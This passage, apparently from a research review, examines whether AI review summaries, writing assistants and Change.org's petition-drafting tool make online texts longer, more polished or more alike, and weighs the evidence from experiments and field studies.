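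Three more studies help test whether the setting explains the disagreement. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found that summaries of reviews for women's sweaters on Amazon led to more reviews but had no significant effect on ratings. Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Examining the Janus Effect of Human-AI Interaction in AI Summaries with Images*, compared the same hotels on two Chinese travel sites, Qunar and Ctrip. After Qunar introduced summaries with images, the number of reviews rose but the proportion containing images fell. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, also studied two Chinese travel sites and found that reviews without pictures became more novel in content after text summaries were introduced.

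| Study | Setting | Number of later reviews | Their text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, conference version | American hotels | Fewer | Very slightly closer to the summary |
| Cheng and colleagues, HEC version | Hotels on the same two sites | Not in abstract | No imitation |
| Koo and colleagues | Not given in the citation | Not given | Closer to the summary |
| Su and colleagues | E-commerce | More | Not given |
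| Sun and Tong | Sweaters on Amazon | More | Not in abstract |
| Zhou and Zhao | Chinese hotels | More | Fewer images, as a share |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chinese travel sites | Not in abstract | More novel, if without images |

The difference between hotels and products can't fully explain the conflict, because Zhou and Zhao found more reviews for hotels too. Qunar's summaries, unlike Tripadvisor's, contained images, so the two studies tested slightly different things.

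A better explanation may be that summaries affect sales as well as writing. Suppose 1,000 people buy a sweater and 5 per cent review it, which makes 50 reviews. If a summary attracts 200 more buyers but lowers the share who review it to 4.5 per cent, the total rises to 54 even though each buyer is less likely to write a review. When a site sells the product itself, the extra buyers post their reviews on that site, but Tripadvisor's readers often book elsewhere. If its summaries led more people to book on Expedia, some of them would have posted their reviews there, and Tripadvisor would seem to lose reviews by comparison. To test this, researchers would need to know how many customers each site had and what share of them wrote a review.

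The findings about text also conflict less than they seem to, because a review can cover the summary's topics and still contain something new, such as which rooms face the nightclub. Zhou and colleagues think reviewers avoid repeating the summary because they want to stand out. But the text summaries in their study also increased the proportion of reviews with pictures. If people with little to say began adding a photo, their reviews would no longer count as text-only, and the average novelty of text-only reviews would rise even if nobody wrote differently.

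### From new reviews to the next summary

How quickly new reviews affect a summary depends on how far back the platform looks. Tripadvisor required enough English reviews from the past 12 months. If its later summaries also use the last year's reviews, by the end of 2024 they drew only on reviews written after the launch. Booking.com requires at least 15 written reviews and looks back three years, according to the travel news site PhocusWire, so older opinions would stay in its summaries longer.

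Even if reviewers imitate AI summaries, the effect doesn't necessarily grow with each round of reviews. Suppose 40 per cent of guests would mention a hotel's location unprompted, and the summary leads a tenth of the rest to mention it too. The share rises to 46 per cent and stays there if the next summary praises the location in the same words. It would keep rising only if the summary became more emphatic, for instance by changing "some guests" to "most guests".

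Points that the summary leaves out may be more likely to disappear from later reviews. Tripadvisor's summaries covered seven attributes of a hotel on average and never more than eight, so a less common complaint might not appear even if several guests made it. If later reviewers mostly repeat the summary, a smaller share of reviews will mention that complaint, but if they mostly add what is missing, it may become common enough to appear in the next summary.

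Fewer reviews also make it more likely that nobody mentions a rare problem, which the next summary then can't include. If one review in 30 mentions noise from the bar and a hotel gets 60 reviews a year, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of that year's reviews mentions it. With 18 per cent fewer reviews, the chance is 19 per cent.

There is reasonable evidence that summaries favour common points and influence readers, but the evidence on how they affect new reviews is mixed. There seems to be no direct evidence on how those new reviews change the next summary. A platform could collect such evidence by leaving one attribute, such as noise, out of the summaries of randomly chosen hotels for a year. Reviews of those hotels should then mention noise less often than reviews of other hotels if reviewers imitate summaries, or more often if reviewers write about what summaries omit.

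## Experiments with stories and essays written with AI help

In controlled experiments, researchers decide who gets AI help and what kind, so they don't have to guess who used it. Most of these experiments have used short stories and essays. AI help has generally improved individual texts but made the texts as a group somewhat less varied.

### Many writers, one source

Suppose a hundred people each need an idea for a story about a sea voyage. On their own, some will write about pirates, some about a grandmother emigrating and some about a late ferry. If they all ask the same model, most may get a better idea than their own, but many will get similar ideas because models give some answers far more often than others. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) warns that this similarity could limit what a society invents, even if each answer is good.

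How much a collection narrows should depend on how much of the text the model supplies. Pick a passage at random from each of two texts. If a model wrote a share m of each text, both passages come from the model with probability m². Call the average similarity of two model passages a, and that of any other two passages h. The expected similarity is then

h + m² × (a − h)

If h is 0.5 and a is 0.8, similarity rises to 0.53 when the model writes a third of each text, and to 0.74 when it writes nine tenths. On this simple account, a tool that suggests phrases reduces a collection's diversity only slightly, while a tool that writes drafts reduces it a lot. The formula assumes that the model's passages don't adapt to the writer, and that people don't use the model's ideas in their own passages.

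### What models write by default

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) named this clustering "generative monoculture". The term means that a model's answers vary less than the human texts available to train it for the same task. They measure it by comparing the spread of an attribute, such as sentiment or topic, in the two sets of texts.

In one test, they took ten reviews of each of 742 books from the site Goodreads, then had five models write up to ten reviews of each book from its title. Software marked every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were all positive.

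| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, untuned | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

These are all old models, but the Llama-2 family includes both a base model, trained to predict text, and versions then tuned to give answers that people like. The base model's reviews were nearly as mixed as those of Goodreads users, so most of the narrowing came with the tuning. People tend to prefer positive text, and the tuned models produced it even for books that divided readers. Each book's reviews also covered a narrower range of topics.

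The models received only a title, so the test shows what they write when the user supplies no opinion. A reader who tells a chatbot that she hated the ending will presumably get a review that mentions it. The Goodreads reviews were also 300 to 700 words long, and people who write reviews of that length may be more critical than most reviewers.

Monoculture also affects which subjects come up. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight open families for the best way to tackle climate change, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics and compared base models with tuned ones. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and alternative economic systems and social or political change much less. When they repeated the test with poverty and homelessness, tuned models mentioned universal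 basic income more often and landlord reform less.

The paper reports that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that figure is an odds ratio. If a small base model mentioned renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, multiplying the odds by 44.7 would mean a large tuned model mentioned them in 92 per cent, less than five times as often. Asking for a single best solution also makes a standard answer more likely. Still, a topic that appears in nine out of ten answers will appear in most texts that start from those answers.

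The favoured topics depend partly on the model. Nuclear energy appeared less often in the open models' output after tuning, but it appeared much more often in output from cheap, fast models made by leading developers. A collection might therefore stay more varied if its writers use chatbots from different companies.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this trade-off in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly gave the writers no AI help, the option to request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or the option to request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI. Their ratings of usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and whether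 it could become a publishable book.

| Change compared with no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The gains went mainly to people who scored low on a word test of creativity. When they could get up to five AI ideas, their stories were rated 10.7 per cent more novel and 11.5 per cent more useful, about the same as stories by the most creative writers. AI ideas made little difference to the most creative writers' ratings.

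The rise in similarity is statistically clear but not large. Stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points on the similarity scale, so the increase is about a tenth of the distance between the most typical and most unusual of them. Writers who received ideas from GPT-4 stayed close to them, and their stories were about 4 points more similar to an AI idea than stories written without help.

The estimated loss of variety is slightly smaller when writers could have five ideas rather than one, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Writers allowed up to five ideas requested only 2.55 on average, and all the ideas came from the same model.

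Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers as a group get less variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that the gains in creativity varied widely between studies and that people's work became more alike only in some settings.

### The model's sentences or the writer's?

Writing with AI might also change the parts people write themselves. Padmakumar and He (2023) could check this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* because their software recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 essays of around 300 words on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay without help, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. When writing with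 a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations.

The writers used both models about equally. They accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions they requested, and the models contributed about a third of the characters in the essays. The researchers then reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same question.

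| | No AI | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word phrases that repeat earlier ones | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays reliably more alike, with an 8 per cent rise in overlap. The rise came from what the model contributed. People's own phrases were about as varied with AI as without it, and their key points were as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. This is consistent with the book reviews, where tuning also accounted for most of the loss of variety.

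Some of the repetition is fairly harmless, since many of the most common phrases in the InstructGPT essays, such as "on animal welfare when humans", echo the essay question. But the number of distinct key points also fell, so the essays lost some variety in what they argued.

If the model's own text reduces diversity, the effect should depend on who writes the first draft. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 379 people who wrote a short essay or story. ChatGPT either polished text the person had written or wrote a first draft for the person to improve. Diversity across writers fell when ChatGPT wrote the first draft, which the researchers list as a drawback of drafting rather than of editing.

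Participants weren't assigned to groups fully at random, because each chose between $3 for writing alone and a randomly set fee of $1.50 to $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT. People who accepted low pay to have a draft written for them may have had less to say. On average, participants were willing to give up 85 cents of the $3 for a draft. If that preference holds outside the laboratory, people most want the kind of help that most reduces variety in writing.

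### Indian writers with American suggestions

A collection of writing can also become less varied because one group starts to write like another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them wrote alone. The rest saw grey autocomplete text from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time, whenever they paused, and could accept it by pressing a key.

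With AI suggestions, the Indian participants moved towards American style. The change affected some of their choices, such as which foods they named, and they also tended to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. Both groups wrote more efficiently with AI, but the Americans gained more.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size, because only 24 Indians wrote without AI and 36 with it. If each person counts as one observation, the two groups must differ by about half a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. A study this small tends to detect an effect only when the effect is large or chance exaggerates it.

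The tasks are closer to reviewing than most in this field, since people wrote briefly about things they knew and liked. A regular at a South Indian restaurant who accepts similar suggestions might explain the food to newcomers and leave out the comparison with other dosas that another regular would want. If Indian reviewers are a small share of a site's users, the average similarity between reviews across the site might hardly change, even if theirs lost much of what set them apart.

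### Changing the model's settings

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice more random. Wu and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-chat and found that the reviews stayed far more positive than human ones. At the most random setting, only about half of the reviews were coherent.

Asking the model to write as a particular person worked somewhat better. With ten personas, the share of books for which Llama-2-chat wrote only positive reviews fell from 82 to 58 per cent. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it stayed above 97 per cent. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) presents personas more favourably, as partners for people developing ideas. This may be because a person who chooses among several voices adds variety that the model lacks on its own.

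Peter and colleagues tried two other approaches on the climate question. When told to brainstorm very different solutions before answering, the models brought back some neglected topics but still rarely mentioned social and economic change. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, came closest to the variety of the base models. It's unclear what the equivalent would be for restaurant reviews, since a model trained on thousands of them might reproduce their clichés.

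### One general assistant or two specialists

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second AI assistant helps. Participants had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and five to write a creative one. Some worked alone, and some got advice from either ChatGPT or Claude. Others used both, with each assistant given a different role, such as finding counterarguments or checking the logic. The table covers the 247 people who produced two usable essays.

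| | No AI | One assistant | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (1–5 scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Mean pairwise similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Ideas became slightly but significantly more alike when people used one assistant, but were about as varied as without AI when they used two. The difference between one assistant and two just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the experiment can't show whether it came from the assistants' separate roles or from the mixture of models, because the researchers changed both at once. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

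The result for a single assistant also shows that advice can make a collection less varied even when people write most of the words themselves. The assistants gave at most 50 words of feedback at a time and were meant to offer suggestions rather than solutions. Ideas still became more alike, even though half of the group used ChatGPT and half used Claude. The passage formula does not include this effect of advice.

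### Where a person adds variety

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each step went to a different person or a fresh run of GPT-4 Turbo. In the mixed versions, people did one kind of step and the model did the rest. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories that began from the same prompt.

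| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 |

Human review hardly made the stories more diverse, because the model could ignore or dilute the comments. Having people write the draft helped less than having them plan the story. Stories made in these two ways were similarly diverse at first, but the model's later revisions removed more diversity from the human drafts than from the stories that followed a human plan. A plan seems to settle what happens in a story, and the model mostly kept those events when it reworded the text.

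Having people revise the stories added the most variety, partly because no model could edit the story afterwards. People also had two chances to revise but only one to plan. Stories revised by people had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed versions, at 4.54 out of 7, although the differences between those versions weren't significant.

The all-AI figure probably exaggerates how uniform AI stories are, because GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and the researchers ran it at a low temperature with the same random seed each time. The AI stories became more varied when the researchers used a higher temperature with different seeds, or when they used personas, but in both cases they were still less varied than the human stories.

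For someone writing a restaurant review, planning would mean listing what happened at dinner before opening the chatbot. Telling the chatbot to "make it less formal" is closer to reviewing. Revising the chatbot's draft could add the most variety, but the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually didn't do it.

### Vague and specific instructions

The user's instruction matters too. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College under three different instructions. The first asked only for an improved essay, the second told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way, and the third asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. No student took part in the rewriting. A related model, GPT-5, then scored all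 the essays on several features.

| Change in the variance of scores | "Improve" | "Your own way" | Specific request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between sentences and paragraphs | −78% | −68% to −69% | −68% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | −52% | +89% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +46% | (+4%) |

The first row shows the strongest convergence. Under the simple request to improve, the least connected third of the essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the best connected third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. A collection can become more uniform just because its worst texts improve, which is mostly good for readers.

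The second row suggests that a specific request can prevent narrowing, but the scores measure the depth of an argument regardless of its content. If GPT-5-mini added the same counterargument to hundreds of essays on the Electoral College, the essays would share more content even if their depth scores still varied. Comparing the arguments themselves would show whether the specific request kept the students' ideas different from one another.

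### Set tasks and real dinners

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to write about assigned subjects. Many probably had little to say and left the model to supply much of the content. A restaurant reviewer already knows what she ate, how long she waited and whether she would go back. If she tells the chatbot, those facts should keep her review different from others. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much AI narrows the content of reviews. They are less likely to exaggerate its effect on wording, because a chatbot can describe different meals in the same cheerful style.

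Writers' personal material keeps a collection of texts varied only if it appears in what they write. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. The essays they studied included college admissions essays, in which applicants usually write about their own lives. GPT-4 had no personal experience to draw on, much like a chatbot given only a restaurant's name when writing a review.

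People may also draw less on their own experience when AI does more of the creative work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that stories written with more AI help relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. The average story also combined more genres, 4.07 with the most AI help compared with 3.45 with none. A review with the same pattern might cover food, service and ambiance but leave out what happened to the reviewer, such as an argument with the waiter.

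*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing experiments cover only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI agents and users. None of the experiments described here sent people to the same restaurant and randomly gave half of them a chatbot to help write their reviews. Petition sites offer some evidence from outside the laboratory, since people who start petitions, like reviewers, have something of their own to say.

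Experiments also differ from review sites in how many people use AI. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, 88 per cent of those who could request an AI idea did so. If only one reviewer in ten used a drafting tool, both reviews would be AI-assisted in one pair out of a hundred. If the tool wrote nine tenths of each assisted review, average similarity would rise by 0.8 per cent of the gap between human and model text. If half of all reviewers used it, the rise would be 20 per cent of the gap. A site with few AI users could therefore look almost as varied as before and still contain a small cluster of nearly interchangeable reviews.

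## Change.org's tool for drafting petitions

On Change.org, the largest online petition service, anyone can write a petition and collect signatures and comments for it. In 2023 the site added a drafting tool built on a model from OpenAI. Within weeks, AI drafts probably made up more than half of new petitions in the countries that had the tool. Because so many petition writers there use AI, researchers can detect effects on variety that would be hard to see where only one writer in ten uses it.

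### Two lines in, a whole petition out

The Transparency Project, a British legal charity, tried an early version of the tool. Users entered a region and a topic, then chose to start from scratch or with a generated draft. Those who chose the draft completed the sentence "I want to…" and answered "why is it personal to you?", usually in a line each. The tool then produced a title and several paragraphs, which users could edit, and displayed a warning that ChatGPT may get facts wrong. The *Change.org petition guide* recommends the tool especially to people who are intimidated by writing their whole story themselves.

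The charity had heard from a woman whose draft cited a 2018 survey by the charity itself, which it had never run. The survey supposedly found that 70 per cent of parents disagreed with how Cafcass, which looks after children's interests in the English family courts, had reported their interviews. When the charity fed similar complaints into the tool, the third draft attributed the same figure to a 2018 survey by Family Law Week, a legal publisher that doesn't survey parents. The second and third drafts also had the same title. These are only a few trials, but they show how people with different grievances can end up with much the same petition, including the made-up figure.

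### Eleven weeks without the tool in Australia

Change.org tested the tool on some users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada from April 2023, and launched it fully there on 2 October. Australians got it in late December. Two employees told the researchers who later studied the launch that internal logistics caused the delay, so it was probably unrelated to how Australian petitions were performing.

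In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the eleven weeks from 2 October to 15 December for a difference-in-differences analysis. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. The main comparison covers English-language petitions from the four countries and excludes the months of testing, when nobody outside the company knew who had the tool. Each data point is a measure for one country in one week, such as the median length of its petitions.

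With this design, researchers don't need to know which petitions AI wrote. Some people in all four countries were already pasting in text from ChatGPT, but that doesn't bias the estimate as long as the practice grew at the same rate in each country. The estimate averages over everyone, including people who ignored the tool, so it understates the change in petitions drafted with it.

The main weakness is that Australia is the only comparison country and produced only about 200 petitions a week. Anything peculiar to Australia that spring could distort the estimate, such as the 14 October referendum on an Indigenous advisory body. The Australian school year also ends in December, and schools are among the most common subjects of petitions. Corpus and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the tool had launched in October 2022 and found no significant effect on wording or support, which makes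 a purely seasonal explanation unlikely. They also got similar results with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India as the comparison.

The researchers built a detector for the tool's drafts to learn how many people used it. The main estimates don't rely on this detector. In the week of 11 December, it flagged 67.9 per cent of petitions in the countries with access and 27.7 per cent in Australia. It was 99 per cent accurate on test petitions, but it also flagged 8.8 per cent of real petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If it wrongly flags human petitions at that rate and misses no AI ones, the true shares were about 65 and 21 per cent. The claim that most petitions in the countries with access came from AI therefore seems safe, at least by December.

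### Longer, harder to read and less repetitive

The table gives the main estimates.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect of access | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length (words) | 110 | +54 | +47 to +60 |
| Median reading grade | 8 | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (0–1) | 0.80 | +0.049 | +0.047 to +0.050 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.240 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |
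| Share with ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −8.2 to −2.5 |

Petitions grew 49 per cent longer, about ten times the relative increase that followed Yelp's checklist. The larger increase is unsurprising because this tool writes whole paragraphs. Across all four countries, the median length rose by 83 per cent, from 110 words to 201. Unless the difference between 49 and 83 per cent comes from how the analysis weights the countries, Australian petitions must have grown longer too, perhaps because more people there were using ChatGPT.

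The reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid level, which rises with sentence and word length, as the Fog index does. A petition gains 1.5 grades if it has about 13 more syllables per hundred words or its sentences are nearly four words longer. The change is clear in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been among the most common verbs. The tool brought in "implement" and "establish". The share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. In Australia, its share jumped around December, when the tool arrived there.

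To measure vocabulary, the researchers counted the different words in every stretch of 50 consecutive words in a petition and averaged the results. A score of 0.80 means an average of 40 different words per stretch, and the tool added between two and three more. Because every stretch is the same length, longer petitions don't automatically score higher or lower.

Many writers seem to have accepted whatever length the model gave them. The most common petition length was 5 to 45 words before the tool was introduced and 200 to 228 words afterwards. When Change.org briefly switched to a different model in mid-2024, petitions across the site got noticeably shorter. The switch probably caused this, since thousands of unconnected people are unlikely to have started writing less at the same time for another reason.

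### Higher marks, but no more support

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score for writing quality was 2.73 for petitions from before the tool was introduced and 3.43 for those written with access to it. For persuasiveness, the averages were 2.46 and 3.12. Both differences are large, at nearly a full standard deviation. However, this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so the differences also include any improvement that came from outside chatbots.

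The raters judged whether a petition's reasons were believable and convincing, but nobody asked them to check whether the reasons were true, so the invented survey of parents would probably have raised a petition's score.

The better writing didn't bring petitions more support. The share with at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The share with ten signatures fell by 5.3 points. That drop is significant in the main analysis, which allows for shocks that hit all countries in the same month, but not when the researchers allow for errors that persist within a country, which widens the range to between −11.6 and +1.0 points. With only four countries, neither method is fully reliable.

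Across all four countries, the share with ten signatures fell only from 39 to 37 per cent. Part of the 5.3 points may therefore come from Australian petitions doing unusually well that spring. It's reasonable to conclude that the tool didn't increase signatures much, but the evidence that it did harm is much weaker.

The number of people publishing petitions stayed within the range that Corpus and colleagues forecast from earlier trends and from countries without the tool. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that an easy tool attracted people who didn't care much about their cause. The mix of people could still have changed, so the researchers also followed individuals.

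### People who wrote a second petition

The researchers found 4,611 people in the three countries with early access who wrote a second petition at least six months after their first. The table compares each person's two petitions, with brackets around changes that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Had the tool for | Change in length | Change in the odds of a comment |
|---|---|---|
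| Neither petition | (+6%) | (−18%) |
| Only the second | +39% | −25% |
| Both | (+7%) | −34% |

The result for length is convincing. The same people wrote much longer petitions once they had the tool, while people whose access didn't change wrote only slightly longer ones. The growth in length across the site therefore can't be due only to a change in who writes petitions.

The evidence on comments is weaker than Corpus and colleagues suggest. They conclude that access is associated with significantly worse outcomes because the fall is significant for people who gained the tool but not for those who never had it. However, the two falls hardly differ. The odds of a comment dropped by a further 9 per cent for people who gained the tool, relative to those who never had it, with a 95 per cent range from a 28 per cent drop to a 16 per cent rise. The steepest fall was among people who had the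 tool for both petitions. Second petitions seem to do worse in general, perhaps because people are more likely to start another petition after a success that was partly luck.

Among 2,697 people whose first petition drew no comments, those with access to the tool did no better with their second petition than those without it. In contrast, AI help often benefits the weakest writers most, as in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment.

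### Why better text didn't bring more signatures

Before Change.org introduced the tool, longer petitions with harder and more varied vocabulary were more likely to attract support. The British Psychological Society's *Complexly worded petitions gather more signatures* describes research with a similar result, with the caveat that the complex petitions may have had more important goals. The tool therefore gave ordinary petitions the length and vocabulary of successful ones, but did not make them successful.

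This makes sense if the features were mostly signs of a knowledgeable and committed writer. Someone who writes 300 words about a dangerous junction probably knows it well, cares about it and will send the petition to all the neighbours. A model can write 300 words for someone who does none of these things. The data fit this account. Before the tool was introduced, each extra point for persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of getting a comment by 2.4, compared with only about 1.2 afterwards. Length also stopped predicting success among petitions of the length the tool usually produced.

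Corpus and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the tool improved the wording but not the substance, because it lacks details about the junction or the people who live nearby. Titles did become slightly less concrete, but that comparison has no control group.

They also consider that readers may have suspected AI and trusted the petitions less, as people did in Knight and colleagues' review experiments. This seems less likely for late 2023, because Change.org didn't tell readers that a petition might come from AI and its home page didn't yet advertise the tool. When Röttger and colleagues showed people AI-assisted political paragraphs without a label, their impressions of the writers mostly improved.

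Finally, people may feel that an AI draft isn't really theirs and so promote it less. This could matter a lot, because petitions get most of their signatures through the writer's friends, social media and the press, and few readers seem to browse the site for causes. Change.org currently keeps a petition out of its search results until it has five signatures, so the first few have to come from people with the link.

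That dependence on friends may be enough to explain why there was no gain. If a writer's sister and colleagues would sign anyway, the text hardly affects whether a petition reaches ten signatures. This dependence wouldn't explain a fall, though there may not have been one.

Change.org could test these explanations with data that outside researchers don't have. If writers promote AI drafts less, those petitions should get fewer visitors. If readers distrust the drafts or find them empty, about as many people should visit, but a smaller share should sign.

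### Did petitions really become more alike?

The researchers calculated the mean pairwise similarity of petitions from the same country and week, using embeddings from an OpenAI model. Access to the tool raised this average by 0.056, or 23 per cent. The percentage means little by itself, because the starting value depends on the embedding model. With a model that gave unrelated petitions a similarity of 0.8, the same increase would be 7 per cent.

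This analysis deserves more caution than the others. The researchers registered their wording and outcome measures in advance but added similarity later. Similarity was a natural thing to measure, and the estimate is far too large to be a chance result of trying several measures. A bigger concern is that petitions got much longer at the same time. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that longer texts can score as more alike regardless of topic. The size of this effect depends on the embedding model, and they didn't test the one that Corpus and colleagues used.

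None of the petition study's many robustness checks holds length constant. The simplest such check would compare only petitions of similar length. Another would replace each petition with a random one of the same length and test whether similarity still rises. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) recommends this second check for all studies of this kind. Here the replacements would have to come from before April 2023, because many later 200-word petitions are AI drafts and would bring back the similarity the check is meant to remove.

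Among the study's petitions about government and public safety, reading grade and vocabulary rose as elsewhere, but length didn't, probably because these petitions were already fairly long. If they also became more alike, length couldn't be the main reason. Corpus and colleagues report wording and outcomes for this group, but not similarity.

Some real convergence is still likely, because everyone who used the tool got the same model with the same hidden instructions, and the drafts had recognisable patterns, such as evenly spaced paragraphs and titles with "implement". Length may well have inflated the 0.056, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

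The average also includes pairs of petitions on unrelated subjects, such as a plea for better school lunches and one against a dam, whereas Padmakumar and He compared essays only with others on the same question. Similarity between such petitions probably reflects a shared style more than shared arguments. Comparing petitions on the same subject would show whether the tool also gives people the same reasons, as happened with the imaginary surveys about Cafcass.

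Vocabulary variety is measured within each petition, so it could rise even as the petitions became more similar to one another. Suppose two people each write a 50-word petition using 40 different words, 15 of which appear in both. Together, the petitions contain 65 different words. Now suppose they use the tool, and each petition contains 42 different words, but 25 appear in both, including "urge", "implement", "safeguard" and "community". Together, the petitions then contain only 59 different words.

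The tool seems to favour American English. The share of petitions with recognisably American spelling and vocabulary rose in Britain, Canada and Australia once people there had access to it, which resembles the shift towards American style among Indian writers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The similarity figures don't measure this convergence between countries, because the researchers compared petitions only within each country. A British petition that came to read like an American one would add to the 0.056 only if it also came to resemble other British petitions.

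Use of the tool may have grown since then. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could start a petition there only through the AI tool. The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of how wider use would affect similarity. If AI drafts made up 65 per cent of petitions with access and 21 per cent without, both petitions were AI drafts in about 42 per cent of pairs with access and 4 per cent without. Assuming that an AI draft and a human petition are no more alike than two human ones, two AI drafts would need a similarity of about 0.39 to account for the 0.056 rise in average similarity. The figure for two petitions from before the tool was 0.24. If everyone used the 2023 version and hardly edited its drafts, the site's average would approach 0.39, an increase nearly three times as large as the one the researchers measured.

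## Tests for convergence on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Kaggle

Change.org launched its drafting tool on a known date, and one country got it later than the others, but forums offer no such comparison. People on the discussion site Reddit or the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange could paste in text from ChatGPT whenever they liked, and the news, the rules and the users all changed in the same years. Researchers therefore usually calculate how similar each month's posts are to one another and look for a change after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. As with the petitions, the usual similarity score also depends on how long the posts are, so a change in length can be mistaken for a change in similarity.

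### What raises the score

Liu and Shu write mean pairwise similarity as

H = (s · s − n) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of texts and s is the sum of their embeddings, each of which has a length of 1. The product s · s is the squared length of that sum. For three reviews with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 3 + 2 × 1.8, or 6.6, so H is 3.6 ÷ 6 = 0.6, the plain average of the three.

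With thousands of texts, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Anything that all the embeddings share makes that average longer, even if it has nothing to do with what the texts mean. For example, if each embedding consists of a common part with a squared length of 0.9 and a part of its own that is unrelated to the others, the texts score about 0.9 even if their meanings are unrelated.

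DeBERTa, an older language model that wasn't trained to compare sentences, comes close to this. It gives random pairs of Reddit comments an average similarity of 0.924, and a single shared direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of that score. BGE and mpnet, two models trained to compare sentences, give random pairs average similarities of 0.520 and 0.111.

### The same comments at ten words and at 150

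Liu had earlier studied 6.06 million comments posted from 2019 to 2025 on two political Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label themselves as left or right. Using DeBERTa, Liu found that comments by right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives became more alike after December 2022, by 0.0081 relative to their earlier trend. The similarity of comments by left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal changed much less. AI seemed to have made the right-leaning users' comments more uniform.

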